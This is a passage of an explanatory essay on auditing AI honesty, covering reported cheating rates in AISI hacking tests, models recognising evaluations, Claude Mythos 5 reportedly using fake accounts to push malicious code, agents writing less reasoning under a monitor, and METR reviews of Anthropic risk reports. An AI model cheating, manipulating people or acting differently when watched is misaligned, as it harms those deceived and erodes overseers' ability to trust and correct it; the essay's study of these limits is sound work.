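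Missed cases also matter when auditors do find dishonesty, because they make the measured rate too low. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests of cheating on hacking exercises, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the language model that looked for cheating may have missed some. If it caught only half, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 28%. These exercises had clear rules and a definite solution, so an auditor of literature reviews would probably miss more.

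### When the model suspects a test

A major advantage of auditing real use over running a constructed test is that the model answers before anyone selects the answer, so the selection cannot influence it. Stand-in tasks and controlled experiments lack this protection, and recent models often infer that they may be in a test.

In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This makes a clean test result much harder to interpret, though a model can consider the possibility without believing it, and one that believes it might still behave as usual.

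Suppose the matched experiment produces 300 failures and the model reports every one. If suspicion doesn't affect its honesty, the upper bound on the share of failures it hides is about 1%. But if suspicion always makes it honest, and it was suspicious in 96% of those cases, only the other 12 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they give an upper bound of about 22%. The model may also have had suspicions that it never wrote down, which would leave fewer than 12.

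Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. The post objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the models' behaviour. The 43% could include cases in which the model became more honest, less honest, or only more careful about its wording.

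Recognizing a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model may be more willing to get around an obstacle if it takes the obstacle for part of a puzzle. The tests still had some value for comparing models, since those that scored better in them also tended to do better in real use. But OpenAI measured whether models obeyed warnings, and a model might react differently to a test of whether it admits a failed step.

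When models can recognize tests, it can also be hard to tell why their behavior improved. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were trained better or because they recognized the test. The same dispute could arise if a model suddenly began to admit its failures on tasks that only experts can check.

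Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a different model continue them from the same point. When that model uses software tools, another language model invents the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

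The kidney question is easier to disguise than most tests because the developer can take a hospital's genuine request, give the model the real papers and ordinary tools, and let it write its review. The developer doesn't have to plant a fault, since literature reviews fail often enough without one. Afterwards, a specialist has to find out what went wrong. The developer also depends on the model's log and reasoning to tell a failure the model hid from one it didn't notice, and models can change what they write when they are being watched. The Chinese report mentions an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor.

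### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of why the company trusts its models, which makes it a useful example of what current evidence can show. The report considers whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. It argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that undetected misalignment limited to certain contexts has low expected harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A model that is honest only where someone can check would be a mild case of such limited misalignment.

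METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They call the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

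METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. They were also assessing the risk of catastrophe, which is very different from the risk of a misleading literature review. Their main reason for reassurance doesn't apply to the kidney case, because a model may lack the capabilities to cause a disaster unnoticed, but any current model can leave out a sentence about a failed step.

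Evidence from real use has a similar limit. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had already been in use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about disasters, which people usually notice, but weaker evidence about hidden failures, which users can easily miss. A million answers without a complaint would show that the rate of dishonesty was at most 3 in a million if users caught every case, but only that it was at most about 3% if they caught one in 10,000.
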